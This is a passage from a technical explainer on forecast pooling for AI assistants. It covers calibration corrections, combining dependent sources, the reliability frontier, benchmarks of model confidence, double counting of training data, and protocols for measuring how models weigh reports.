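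Fitting a curve to all the groups together avoids this. For the study's five groups, the formula above fits best with a at about −3.1 and b at about 1.5, which corrects a stated 0.80 to about 0.25 and a stated 0.90 to about 0.52. The model's figures were too high, but because b is above 1, they were not too extreme. Moving them all towards 0.50, a common remedy for overconfidence, would not have solved the problem.

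### Why averaging calibrated forecasts spoils their calibration

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) show in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the middle.

For example, suppose half of all claims are true, and two calibrated sources each give either 0.80 or 0.20, based on conditionally independent evidence. When both give 0.80, their average is also 0.80, but 94% of such claims are true, compared with 6% when both give 0.20.

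The general proof has three steps. In it, p and q are the two forecasts, and m is their average with weights w and 1 − w.

1. Because p is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, and the same is true of q. The covariance of m with the outcome is therefore w × variance of p + (1 − w) × variance of q.
2. The variance of m equals that same sum minus w(1 − w) × variance of (p − q).
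3. If m were calibrated, its covariance with the outcome would equal its variance, so p − q could never vary. Since p and q both average to the base rate, they would always be equal.

If the forecasts ever differ, the covariance is larger than the variance. The frequency of true claims then rises, on average, by more than one point for each one-point rise in the average forecast. In the example it rises by 1.47 points, so the average forecast is underconfident.

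Ranjan and Gneiting propose correcting the average with a beta transform, which passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. This function is a curve from 0 to 1 with two parameters that the assistant fits to past outcomes. If both parameters are 1, the average stays the same. If both are 3, an average of m becomes 10m³ − 15m⁴ + 6m⁵, which moves 0.80 to 0.942 and fits the example almost exactly. In the running example, it moves the average of 0.75 to 0.896, close to the 0.903 that Bayes' rule gives for separate evidence. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that the same transform can recalibrate a single forecast.

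Hora found that averaging can improve calibration if the original forecasts are overconfident (reviewed in *Forecast combinations*, 2022). Suppose the two sources in the example state 0.95 and 0.05 where their evidence justifies 0.80 and 0.20. When both state 0.95, their average is 0.95 and 94% of the claims are true, because the sources' overconfidence almost cancels out the underconfidence of averaging. But this depends on the sources having separate evidence. If one copied the other, only 80% of those claims would be true.

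### Learning weights from past results

An assistant can choose the weights that would have given the lowest average logarithmic penalty on past questions, instead of choosing them by judgement. In the example of two calibrated sources, a long record would give these results.

| Weight on each source's log-odds | Result when both give 0.80 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.429 |
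| 0.75 | 0.889 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.374 |
| 1.5 | 0.985 | 0.399 |

The best weight for each source is 1, as in the multiplicative pool. If one source always copied the other, the same procedure would give a total weight of 1 instead of 2. The procedure also handles the site that gives every bridge 0.70, because a figure that never changes can't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

Without a track record, there is little reason to use unequal weights. Besides minimising divergence, de Carvalho and colleagues tried two other ways of weighting four experts who had estimated how likely a piece of equipment was to survive. Choosing the weights that made the pool most uncertain put all the weight on one expert, and the resulting pool had a likelihood of 0.211 on the observed data, nine survivals in ten trials. Treating the weights as unknown and averaging over them gave each expert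 a weight between 0.23 and 0.26 and the pool a likelihood of 0.255, compared with 0.254 for exactly equal weights.

An assistant can also update its weights after every question. Neyman and Roughgarden designed a method for logarithmic pooling that starts with equal weights. In each round it does the following:

1. It fixes the weights before it sees the forecasts.
2. It pools the forecasts, observes the outcome and calculates the logarithmic penalty.
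3. It shifts weight in the direction that would have reduced that penalty, using small steps.

The method's regret is its total penalty minus that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds, the expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee requires calibrated experts. Suppose instead that two uncalibrated experts start with equal weight and forecast for 100 rounds. In the first round, one expert assigns a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to what actually happens, while the other assigns 0.50. The pool's penalty is about 50, compared with 0.69 for the second expert. If the second expert assigns probability 1 to what happens in every later round, the method can never make up the loss. A calibrated expert could make the first-round mistake only with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove the guarantee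 for approximately calibrated experts, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

A web page that confidently states a falsehood violates even this weaker condition if the assistant reads the statement as a probability of 1. The assistant should therefore recalibrate its sources before it uses the method. The weights must also sum to one, so for a yes/no claim the pooled estimate can never lie outside the range of the two estimates, however independent their evidence is.

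### Separating reading from arithmetic

An assistant can combine evidence with a fixed rule outside the language model. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes that a model read each source separately and report what the source supports, a reliability category, a reason and where the information came from. The rule then adds up the evidence. The categories depend on observable features, such as the source's length and whether the model gave a grounded reason, because models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

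For each category, the designer estimates from past cases how often the model's reading affirms true claims and how often it affirms false ones. The weight of an affirmation is the logarithm of the resulting likelihood ratio. Wu gives rates for three illustrative categories, and the last column below applies them to an assistant that starts at 0.70.

| Affirms true claims | Affirms false claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an affirmation |
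|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 1.57 | 0.786 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 0.875 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.978 |

The rule also counts sources that the model consulted but that did not affirm the claim. In one of Wu's examples, the claim starts at 0.20, and each source affirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If two of three sources affirm the claim, its probability is about 0.39. If two of six do, it is about 0.001. A system that counts only affirmations would treat the two cases the same. The rule only works for sources that had a chance to affirm the claim, so a page that the search engine never returned is not necessarily evidence against it.

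The sum is exact if the sources are conditionally independent, the rates are correct, and the category is independent of whether the claim is true. Wu expects the last condition to fail, since a model is more likely to find a grounded reason for a true claim. Splitting the work also prevents the model from reasoning across sources, so Wu recommends putting all the sources in one prompt when they are few, similar and uncontested. Wu's running system still uses hand-set weights, and none of the experiments tests the proposed rule.

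*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts from training data whether a model will become misaligned, provides some evidence for an outside rule. Given the same four signals, a trained rule and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases about equally well (0.801 and 0.785, where 0.5 is chance), but GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were much less well calibrated. The comparison favours the trained rule because it had learned from past outcomes, while the language model had only a prompt.

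### The reliability frontier

Whether it helps to consult a source also depends on how well the model would do without it. Kawada and Kellis express this with three accuracies for a given type of question: G with no source, P⁺ when the source suggests a correct answer, and P⁻ when it suggests a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is

r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻.

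This rises steadily with r, as long as correct suggestions lead to better answers than wrong ones. Setting it equal to G gives the reliability at which consulting the source makes no difference, which Kawada and Kellis call the reliability frontier:

frontier = (G − P⁻) ÷ (P⁺ − P⁻).

The source helps above the frontier and does harm below it. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time and the assistant faces equal numbers of hard and easy questions.

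| Questions | G | P⁺ | P⁻ | Frontier | Accuracy with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.740 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.862 | 0.864 |

The source is well above the frontier on hard questions but below it on easy ones, where consulting it lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.864. Consulting it only on hard questions gives an overall accuracy of 0.820, compared with 0.802 for always consulting it and 0.550 for never consulting it. A rule based on the source alone cannot match 0.820, because it means consulting the source on both kinds of question or on neither.

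The calculation assumes that the model responds to suggestions in the same way however reliable the source is. An ideal Bayesian who knew the source's reliability could ignore a suggestion whenever it was too weak to change the answer, so consulting the source would never lower its expected accuracy. The frontier is therefore a guide for models that give suggestions the wrong weight, as the models in these experiments did.

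Kawada and Kellis measured the frontier for nine open models on arithmetic problems, using wrong suggestions close to the correct answer. They estimated each model's unaided accuracy on each problem from repeated attempts. On problems the models almost never solved alone, a wrong suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it gave them roughly the right number. On problems they solved alone 76.3% of the time, it cut accuracy to 22.4%, and on problems they always solved alone, to 40.8%.

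The frontier therefore rose steeply with competence, from −0.03 or lower to at least 0.95 in every model. At an unaided accuracy of 10%, it was below zero in eight of the nine models, so even a source that was always slightly wrong would help. In five models, it exceeded 1 for some problems, where even correct suggestions lowered accuracy.

A simple rule lost less accuracy than this range suggests. With a source that was right 80% of the time and competence spread evenly over the range studied, always consulting was the best source-only rule in every model. It lost at most 9.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with consulting only when the source was above the frontier, whereas never consulting lost 18 to 35 points. The assistant should therefore consult a fairly reliable source by default and make exceptions for questions it is very likely to get right alone. It needs a good estimate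 of its own accuracy to identify those questions.

### How good models' own estimates are

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each state its probability of being right. The models' Brier scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

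These scores reflect resolution as well as calibration. Ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The best models were somewhat underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They stated 25% confidence but guessed correctly more often than that.

Even on the same task, some models are overconfident and others underconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on simple questions about charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it answered only 84.3% correctly. Fable 5's average confidence was 89.3%, but it answered 97.1% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 97.9% nearly matched its accuracy of 97.1%.

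That result doesn't carry over to harder tasks. When models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, adding irrelevant files lowered Gemini's accuracy from 85.2% to 67.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 82.9% to 78.9%. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A correction fitted to chart questions could therefore be badly wrong for document searches.

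Retrieved text can also worsen calibration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found average calibration errors above 0.4 for four small open models that answered questions with retrieved passages. When they gave two of the models a correct passage and two passages that contradicted it, calibration error was about a third higher than with the correct passage alone, but stated confidence barely changed. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident. A correction for a model's estimates before retrieval may therefore not suit its estimates afterwards.

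Some widely reported figures measure guessing rather than calibration. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

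A low hallucination rate shows that a model usually declines when it doesn't know the answer, but not that its probabilities are accurate. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions, gets 60 right and states a probability of 0.60 each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. Another model declines 38 of the questions and gets 60 of the other 62 right, stating 0.80 each time. Its hallucination rate is only 5%, but it is badly underconfident, since 97% of its answers are correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it says. To correct a model's stated probability of 0.70 before pooling, an assistant needs a record of the probabilities the model stated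 and how often it was right, which a hallucination rate doesn't provide.

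## Weights when sources share information

A track record shows how far to trust one source, but not how much a second source adds to the first. Suppose the assistant estimates the probability of the bridge claim at 0.70, then retrieves three pages that affirm it. Each page affirms two thirds of true claims and one third of false ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the pages are conditionally independent, their joint ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the probability rises to 0.949. If two of them are copies of the third, the joint ratio is only 2, and the probability rises to 0.824.

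### The effective number of sources

Most sets of web pages are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a dependent set is worth. In the simplest case, n equally accurate sources estimate a quantity with normally distributed errors, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result as

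effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each error has variance v, the average of k independent errors has variance v/k. The average of n errors with pairwise correlation r has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

With an error correlation of r = 0.3, three pages count as 3/1.6 = 1.875 independent ones. The assistant raises the likelihood ratio of 2 to the power 1.875, which gives 3.67, and its probability becomes 0.895. The effective number of pages never exceeds 1/r, however many the assistant adds.

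| Error correlation | Three pages | Ten pages | Unlimited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.930 | 0.989 | 0.9996 |
| 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.938 | 0.959 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |

When the errors of retrieved pages have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, any number of those pages gives less information than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that an extra correlated expert usually adds "very little".

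Correlations this high are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the forecasters' errors at *Time* were also correlated at 0.60, the 13 people provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. The equivalent number could be higher, because forecasts that follow the same real changes are correlated even when their errors are not.

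A less accurate source can be the better one to add if its errors are less correlated with those of the sources the assistant already has. Suppose the assistant has one page with an error variance of 1. A second page with the same variance and an error correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance of the combined estimate to 0.90. An independent page with twice the variance would reduce it to 0.67.

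For yes/no claims, the formula is exact if each source's evidence is a normally distributed signal, but only approximate if the sources simply affirm or deny. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact answers for a model in which several reports repeat one source's verdict and each occasionally misstates it. When each report was right 65% of the time and the correlation between reports was 0.3, three that agreed counted as 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.875 by the formula. In the same model, the three bridge pages would raise the probability to 0.883 instead of 0.895. Similarly, in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs could sometimes calculate the effective number exactly for experts who state probabilities, but in other cases could only place limits on it.

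An assistant can estimate r from past claims by checking how often two sites are wrong together. If each site is wrong a third of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 11% of claims. If both are wrong on about 18%, the correlation is 0.3.

Sometimes the assistant can identify the shared evidence, and then it doesn't need r. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* studies opinions that share evidence like this. Suppose all three pages rely on a railway directory with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each page also has separate evidence with a ratio of 1.33, so that each page's combined ratio is 2. The assistant should count the directory once and each page's separate evidence once. The joint ratio is then 1.5 × 1.33³ = 3.56, and the probability is 0.892.

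### Negative weights

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model that allows for dependence between sources and found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to it. When errors are normally distributed, the appropriate weight for a source can be negative.

Suppose a careful page dates the bridge's opening to 1894, with a typical error of one year, and a careless page dates it to 1897, with a typical error of two years. Both pages are based on the same misleading map, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 4/3 for the careful page and −1/3 for the careless one, which give 1893, earlier than either page's date. The shared error tends to be larger on the careless page, so its later date suggests that the careful page's date is slightly late too.

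According to *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), the less accurate source gets a negative weight exactly when the correlation is greater than the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here. Negative weights also require an accurate figure for the correlation, according to the same paper. If the true correlation between the two pages were 0.2, the weights above would give an error variance of 1.87, compared with 1 for the careful page alone.

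An assistant seldom has a long enough record to know the correlation that well, so it should usually set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that ruling out negative weights has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances. This makes the weights less sensitive to chance patterns in a short record.

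### Why the reports alone are not enough

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) defines a redundant report as one that adds no information about the truth once the assistant has taken the earlier reports into account. The definition doesn't depend on wording or authorship. For example, a translation of an earlier page can be redundant. A page that repeats the earlier one word for word is not redundant if its writer checked the claim against the parish register.

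Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can always distinguish copying from independent agreement. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both affirm it. The correct probability is 0.700 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same probability, which must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

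The proof shows that no method is right in every case, but the assistant can still allow for both possibilities. Suppose it thinks the three bridge pages are equally likely to be copies or independent.

- If the pages are copies, all three affirm a true claim with probability 2/3 and a false one with probability 1/3.
- If they are independent, the probabilities are 8/27 and 1/27.
- Averaging the two cases gives 0.481 for a true claim and 0.185 for a false one, a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

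The assistant's probability for the claim rises to 0.858, closer to the value for copied pages than to the value for independent pages. Copies always agree, so the pages' agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 72%.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct claims. Two pages written independently would give the same opening date if both had it right, but they are unlikely to misspell the engineer's name in the same unusual way.

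Pages with a common origin can still add information, because one reader may notice something that another missed. Bara models this by giving the original document its own error and each reader a further error. More readings average out the readers' errors but not the document's, so accuracy improves only up to a limit. When the readers' errors are independent, r is the document's share of the total error variance. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, r is higher and the limit on accuracy is lower.

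### An experiment with 20,000 model calls

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it could not have learned the answers in training. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The memos also contained errors, so a perfect reading could still miss the true revenue.

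A separate formula combined the model's estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated the reports as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The range had narrowed much more than the accuracy had improved.

In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of original memos they came from. With one memo, the same formula's range contained the truth 40.0% of the time. With 16 memos, this rose to 92.7%, the same as for a formula that accounted for the reports' origins. The overconfidence therefore came from treating related reports as independent, not from the number of reports.

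A formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo, but treated the model's reading errors as independent, had coverage as low as 85.0%. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of 0.719 between its reading errors on the same memo. Bara's estimates imply a total error correlation of about 0.81, so 32 readings of one memo carried only about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. A formula that allowed for the repeated mistakes kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test it after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated its parameters from separate data.

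Bara also tested a common defence against copying, which groups reports by how similar their text is and counts each group once. For each company, four reports came from either one memo or four. A program replaced each report's explanation with standard text in similar or different wording, leaving its numerical estimate unchanged. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

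At every setting of the similarity threshold, the method made at least one of two errors more than 84% of the time: merging similarly worded reports from different memos, or separating differently worded reports from the same memo.

This test was deliberately hard because the replacement text contained no clues about where a report came from, while real pages often contain clues such as quotations, links and shared mistakes. The experiment also used only one small model and one kind of document. It shows that similarity can fail badly, especially when someone rewrites a page to look independent, but it doesn't measure how often similarity fails on ordinary web pages.

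### When the model has already read the page

An assistant built on a trained model has an additional problem, because a retrieved page, or the document it relies on, may already have shaped the model's own estimate. The base-rate formula, which adds the two log-odds and subtracts the base rate's, assumes that the model's evidence and the page's are separate. If they overlap, the assistant also has to subtract the evidence that the model already took from the page:

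final log-odds = own log-odds + reported log-odds − base-rate log-odds − log-odds already taken from the page.

In the running example, with a base rate of 0.50, the same estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 can lead to three different answers.

| What the model's 0.70 reflects | Log-odds already taken from the page | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence separate from the page | 0 | 0.903 |
| Only an incomplete memory of the page | 0.847 | 0.800 |
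| All the page's evidence, and other evidence against the claim | 1.386 | 0.700 |

An assistant that answers 0.903 in the last two cases has counted some of the page's evidence twice. The same double counting can occur with the three pages that each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If all three copy a document whose evidence the model's estimate already fully reflects, the correct answer is 0.70, not 0.824 or 0.949.

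The problem also arises between AI agents. Suppose the assistant asks a second agent that runs on the same model and has looked nothing up, and it also answers 0.70. Adding the log-odds would give 0.845, but the second agent has only repeated the assistant's own estimate. However, Bara notes that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement the report from what it learned in training. The paraphrase can then contain new information.

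Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on overlap between training and retrieval, in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then let the larger ones retrieve either new documents or documents from their own training data. Retrieving training documents gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones.

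This suggests that models retain only part of their training data, so a page they were trained on can still be useful. But Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and the probability of the correct answer, not whether the models gave the page too much weight. Counting a correct page twice also raises the probability of the correct answer, so double counting could look like a benefit. Much larger models may also retain more of their training data.

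There is no direct evidence on this kind of double counting. A suitable experiment would train two models that differ only in whether a page was in their training data, then show both the page and compare their changes in log-odds with the correct changes. *Zero-RAG* (2025) removes documents from a retrieval collection if they overlap heavily with information already stored in the model, to cut costs and avoid distracting the model. This could also prevent some double counting, but it would remove details that the model recalls poorly.

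Until there is better evidence, an assistant can look for signs of overlap:

- **Dates.** A page first published after the model's training data ends can't have influenced the model. Its source still can, as when a new article repeats an old encyclopedia entry. An earlier date shows only that overlap is possible.
- **A search of the training data.** For models with public training data, a search can show whether the page or its distinctive phrases were included. It can't show how much the model retained, and outsiders cannot search most commercial models' data.
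- **The model's answers without the page.** The earlier test with an unnamed bridge can suggest that the estimate owes nothing to the page. If the model can recall unusual details from the page, overlap is likely.

### Policies for unknown dependence

When an assistant doesn't know how its sources are related, the simplest cautious policy is to count each evidence root once. This is exactly right for copies, but if the three bridge pages are independent, it discards two thirds of their evidence, measured in log-odds.

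Shao and colleagues calculated the average loss, measured as excess Brier score, for two sources with three reports each. Counting only the first report from each source gave a loss of 0.0447 when all the reports were independent, 0.0235 when reports from the same source had a correlation of 0.3, and zero when they were copies. Two models that followed an instruction to count this way had about the same loss when the reports were independent. Taking the majority verdict of each source's reports and counting it as one report reduced the loss to 0.0188 for independent reports and 0.0052 for correlated ones. An assistant that counts each source once should therefore read all of its reports, not just the first.

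Another policy is to discount related sources as a group. Wu's *Split the Labor* groups sources with a common origin and multiplies their total evidence by 1/(1 + (n − 1) × r), which Bara shows is exact in the Gaussian model with equal correlations. With r set at 0.3, three pages that are actually independent lose 37.5% of their evidence. The assistant has to choose r, but even a rough value avoids the errors of treating the sources as fully independent or fully redundant.

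Covariance intersection, the engineers' method for measurements with unknown correlation, needs no estimate of r. Julier and Uhlmann introduced it in 1997. For two estimates of one quantity, with variances V₁ and V₂, the combined variance V satisfies

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂,

where w is between 0 and 1. As Koliander and colleagues explain, this is a logarithmic pool of Gaussian beliefs, with weights that sum to one.

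According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), covariance intersection is consistent whatever the true correlation, meaning that it never overstates the precision of its estimate. Graf's *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) also presents it as a conservative method for unknown dependence. Suppose that two estimates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. Their average has a true variance of (1 + r)/2, which can't exceed 1, and covariance intersection reports 1. If the estimates are independent, the true variance is 0.5, so the method reports only half of the available precision. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method as pessimistic because it can't use independent information.

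Engineers usually choose w to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. If one estimate is more certain in every respect, this choice gives that estimate all the weight and ignores the other, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out. For a single quantity, the method therefore just picks the more certain estimate. It is more useful for several quantities at once, such as a bridge's opening date and its cost, when each source is more certain about one of them.

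The guarantee about variance doesn't carry over directly to yes/no claims. A logarithmic pool whose weights sum to one keeps the probability within the range of the inputs, but copies of a page can still outweigh the assistant's own estimate. If that estimate is 0.70 and a page gives 0.20, the equal-weight pool is 0.433. If the assistant retrieves nine copies of the page and weights all ten opinions equally, the pool falls to 0.238. The assistant should therefore divide the weight among original sources of evidence rather than among pages.

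The next table gives each policy's excess Brier score when three pages, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, affirm the bridge claim. It covers the cases where the pages are independent, where they are copies of one another, and where they are copies of a document that the model's estimate already fully reflects. The logarithmic pool uses a probability of 0.667 for each page, which assumes that the page's author started at even odds.

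| Policy | Answer | Independent (correct: 0.949) | Copies (correct: 0.824) | Already in the estimate (correct: 0.700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 0.949 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| Discount the block, r = 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| Count the root once | 0.824 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pool of all four opinions | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The block discount is a good compromise if the model's own estimate is separate from the pages. If the model has probably read their common source, counting that source once is safer. The logarithmic pool does best only when the pages add nothing new.

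An assistant that knows something about where the pages got their information can do better than by treating them all the same way. Split covariance intersection, an engineering variant of covariance intersection, separates errors known to be independent from errors whose correlation is unknown. If one of the three authors inspected the parish register in person and the other two give no source, the assistant can count that author's page in full and the other two pages as one, which gives a joint ratio of 4 and a probability of 0.903.

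## How to measure departures from a pooling rule

A researcher can find out how a model combines its own estimate with a report by comparing its answers before and after showing it the report. Repeating or rewording a question can also change a model's answer, so the report may not be the only cause of a difference.

### A protocol

1. Ask for the model's own estimate in a fresh context, which is a new conversation with no earlier messages and no retrieved text. Repeat the question several times and average the log-odds.
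2. Fix the source's likelihood ratio by describing the source in the prompt, or estimate the ratio from the source's record on past claims.
3. Open another fresh context and present the report with the question.
4. Record the final estimate by the same method, again over several runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a neutral text instead of the report.
6. Do all this for many claims with a wide range of own estimates, using reports of different strengths that affirm or deny.

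Step 3 leaves out the model's first answer because a model may stick to an answer it can see. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares a model with an ideal Bayesian observer using conditions that hide the first answer. Step 5 isolates the effect of asking again. In the auditing task of *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a neutral second request barely moved the estimate in ten settings. Step 6 varies the starting estimate because the correct change depends on it. A denial from a source that is right 80% of the time should lower an estimate of 0.50 by 30 percentage points, but an estimate of 0.90 by only 21.

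The easiest way to set the likelihood ratio is to state how the source behaves. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives models four-option questions with a prediction from a source described as right with a given probability and otherwise picking evenly among the wrong options. At 80%, the ratio for the predicted option against any other is 0.80/0.067, or 12. At 25%, the ratio is 1, so the prediction should not change the model's estimate. The 25% case is therefore a good null test, and both models tested this way failed it. They moved towards the predicted option even when the stated reliability was 0%, which rules that option out.

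A source's track record also determines a ratio. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives an exact formula for sources of uncertain reliability. If every level of reliability was equally likely at the start, a source that was right in seven of eight earlier reports has a ratio of (7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4, and one that was right in four of eight has a ratio of (4 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 1.

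If the source reports a probability, the researcher can subtract the base rate's log-odds from that probability's log-odds, as in the base-rate formula. *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter* (2026) points out that calibration alone does not make this step exact.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people use advice usually report the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the adviser that a person moves:

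weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (source's estimate − own estimate).

An assistant that moves from 0.70 to 0.75 after reading a page at 0.80 has given the page a weight of 0.5, because it moved half the distance to the page's estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes this measure to Harvey and Fischer and to Yaniv, and reports a typical average of 0.3 for people. It also cites Soll and Larrick's warning that an average can hide a mixture of strategies. Someone who ignores advice half the time and fully adopts it the other half has the same average weight as someone who always moves halfway.

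The measure works best for quantities, such as the distance between two cities, where the best answer usually lies between the two estimates. For probabilities, the correct answer often lies beyond both estimates, as in the running example, where the answer for separate evidence is 0.903 and has a weight of 2.03.

Researchers usually treat weights outside the range 0 to 1 as anomalies. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets weights above 1 to 1 and suggests that giving advice more than full weight may be conceptually impossible. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moves out-of-range weights to the nearer of 0 and 1, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* drops them. This affects few human answers, about 3% in each of the last two studies. But if an assistant correctly answers 0.903, these methods would either record it as having copied the page or remove its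 answer from the data.

The measure is also unreliable when the two estimates nearly agree. If the assistant's own estimate is 0.78 and the page's is 0.80, random variation of 0.02 in the final answer changes the weight by 1. If both estimates are 0.80, the weight is undefined, although separate evidence behind the two estimates would justify a final answer of 0.941.

The weight can change even when trust does not. Suppose a page affirms a claim, its likelihood ratio is 3, and the researcher records the page's estimate as 1. A perfect Bayesian gives the page a weight of 0.50 when starting from 0.50, 0.58 from 0.70 and 0.64 from 0.90. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews studies finding that people tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. A test should therefore vary the distance between the two estimates and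 report the results for each distance separately.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, use a related formula for a model that combines two outside predictions. A prediction's weight is the distance between the final answer and the other prediction, divided by the sum of the final answer's distances from both. With predictions of 0.70 and 0.80, a final answer of 0.767 gives the higher prediction a weight of 0.667. A final answer of 0.90 gives it the same weight, so the formula cannot distinguish averaging the predictions from moving beyond both.

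### Distance from the correct answer

When the likelihood ratio is known, the researcher can compare the assistant's answer with the correct one. Suppose the assistant's own estimate is 0.70 and it reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct answer is 0.875, but the assistant's answer is 0.90.

| | Probability | Log-odds | Shift from own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 0.70 | 0.847 | |
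| Correct answer | 0.875 | 1.946 | 1.099 |
| Model's answer | 0.90 | 2.197 | 1.350 |

The model's shift is 1.23 times as large as it should be.

The excess Brier score measures what this mistake costs. If the correct probability is b and the model states q, the claim is true with probability b, so the expected Brier score is b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q². As Shao and colleagues show, this equals

b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

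No answer can avoid the first term. The second is the excess Brier score, here 0.025², or 0.0006, on top of an unavoidable 0.1094.

The same overreaction can reduce accuracy much more in other cases. If the report denies the claim with a ratio of one third, the correct answer is 0.438. A shift 1.23 times the correct size takes the model to 0.377, and the excess Brier score is 0.0037, about six times as high as before. The size of the shift shows how the model treats evidence, while the accuracy it loses is measured by the excess Brier score.

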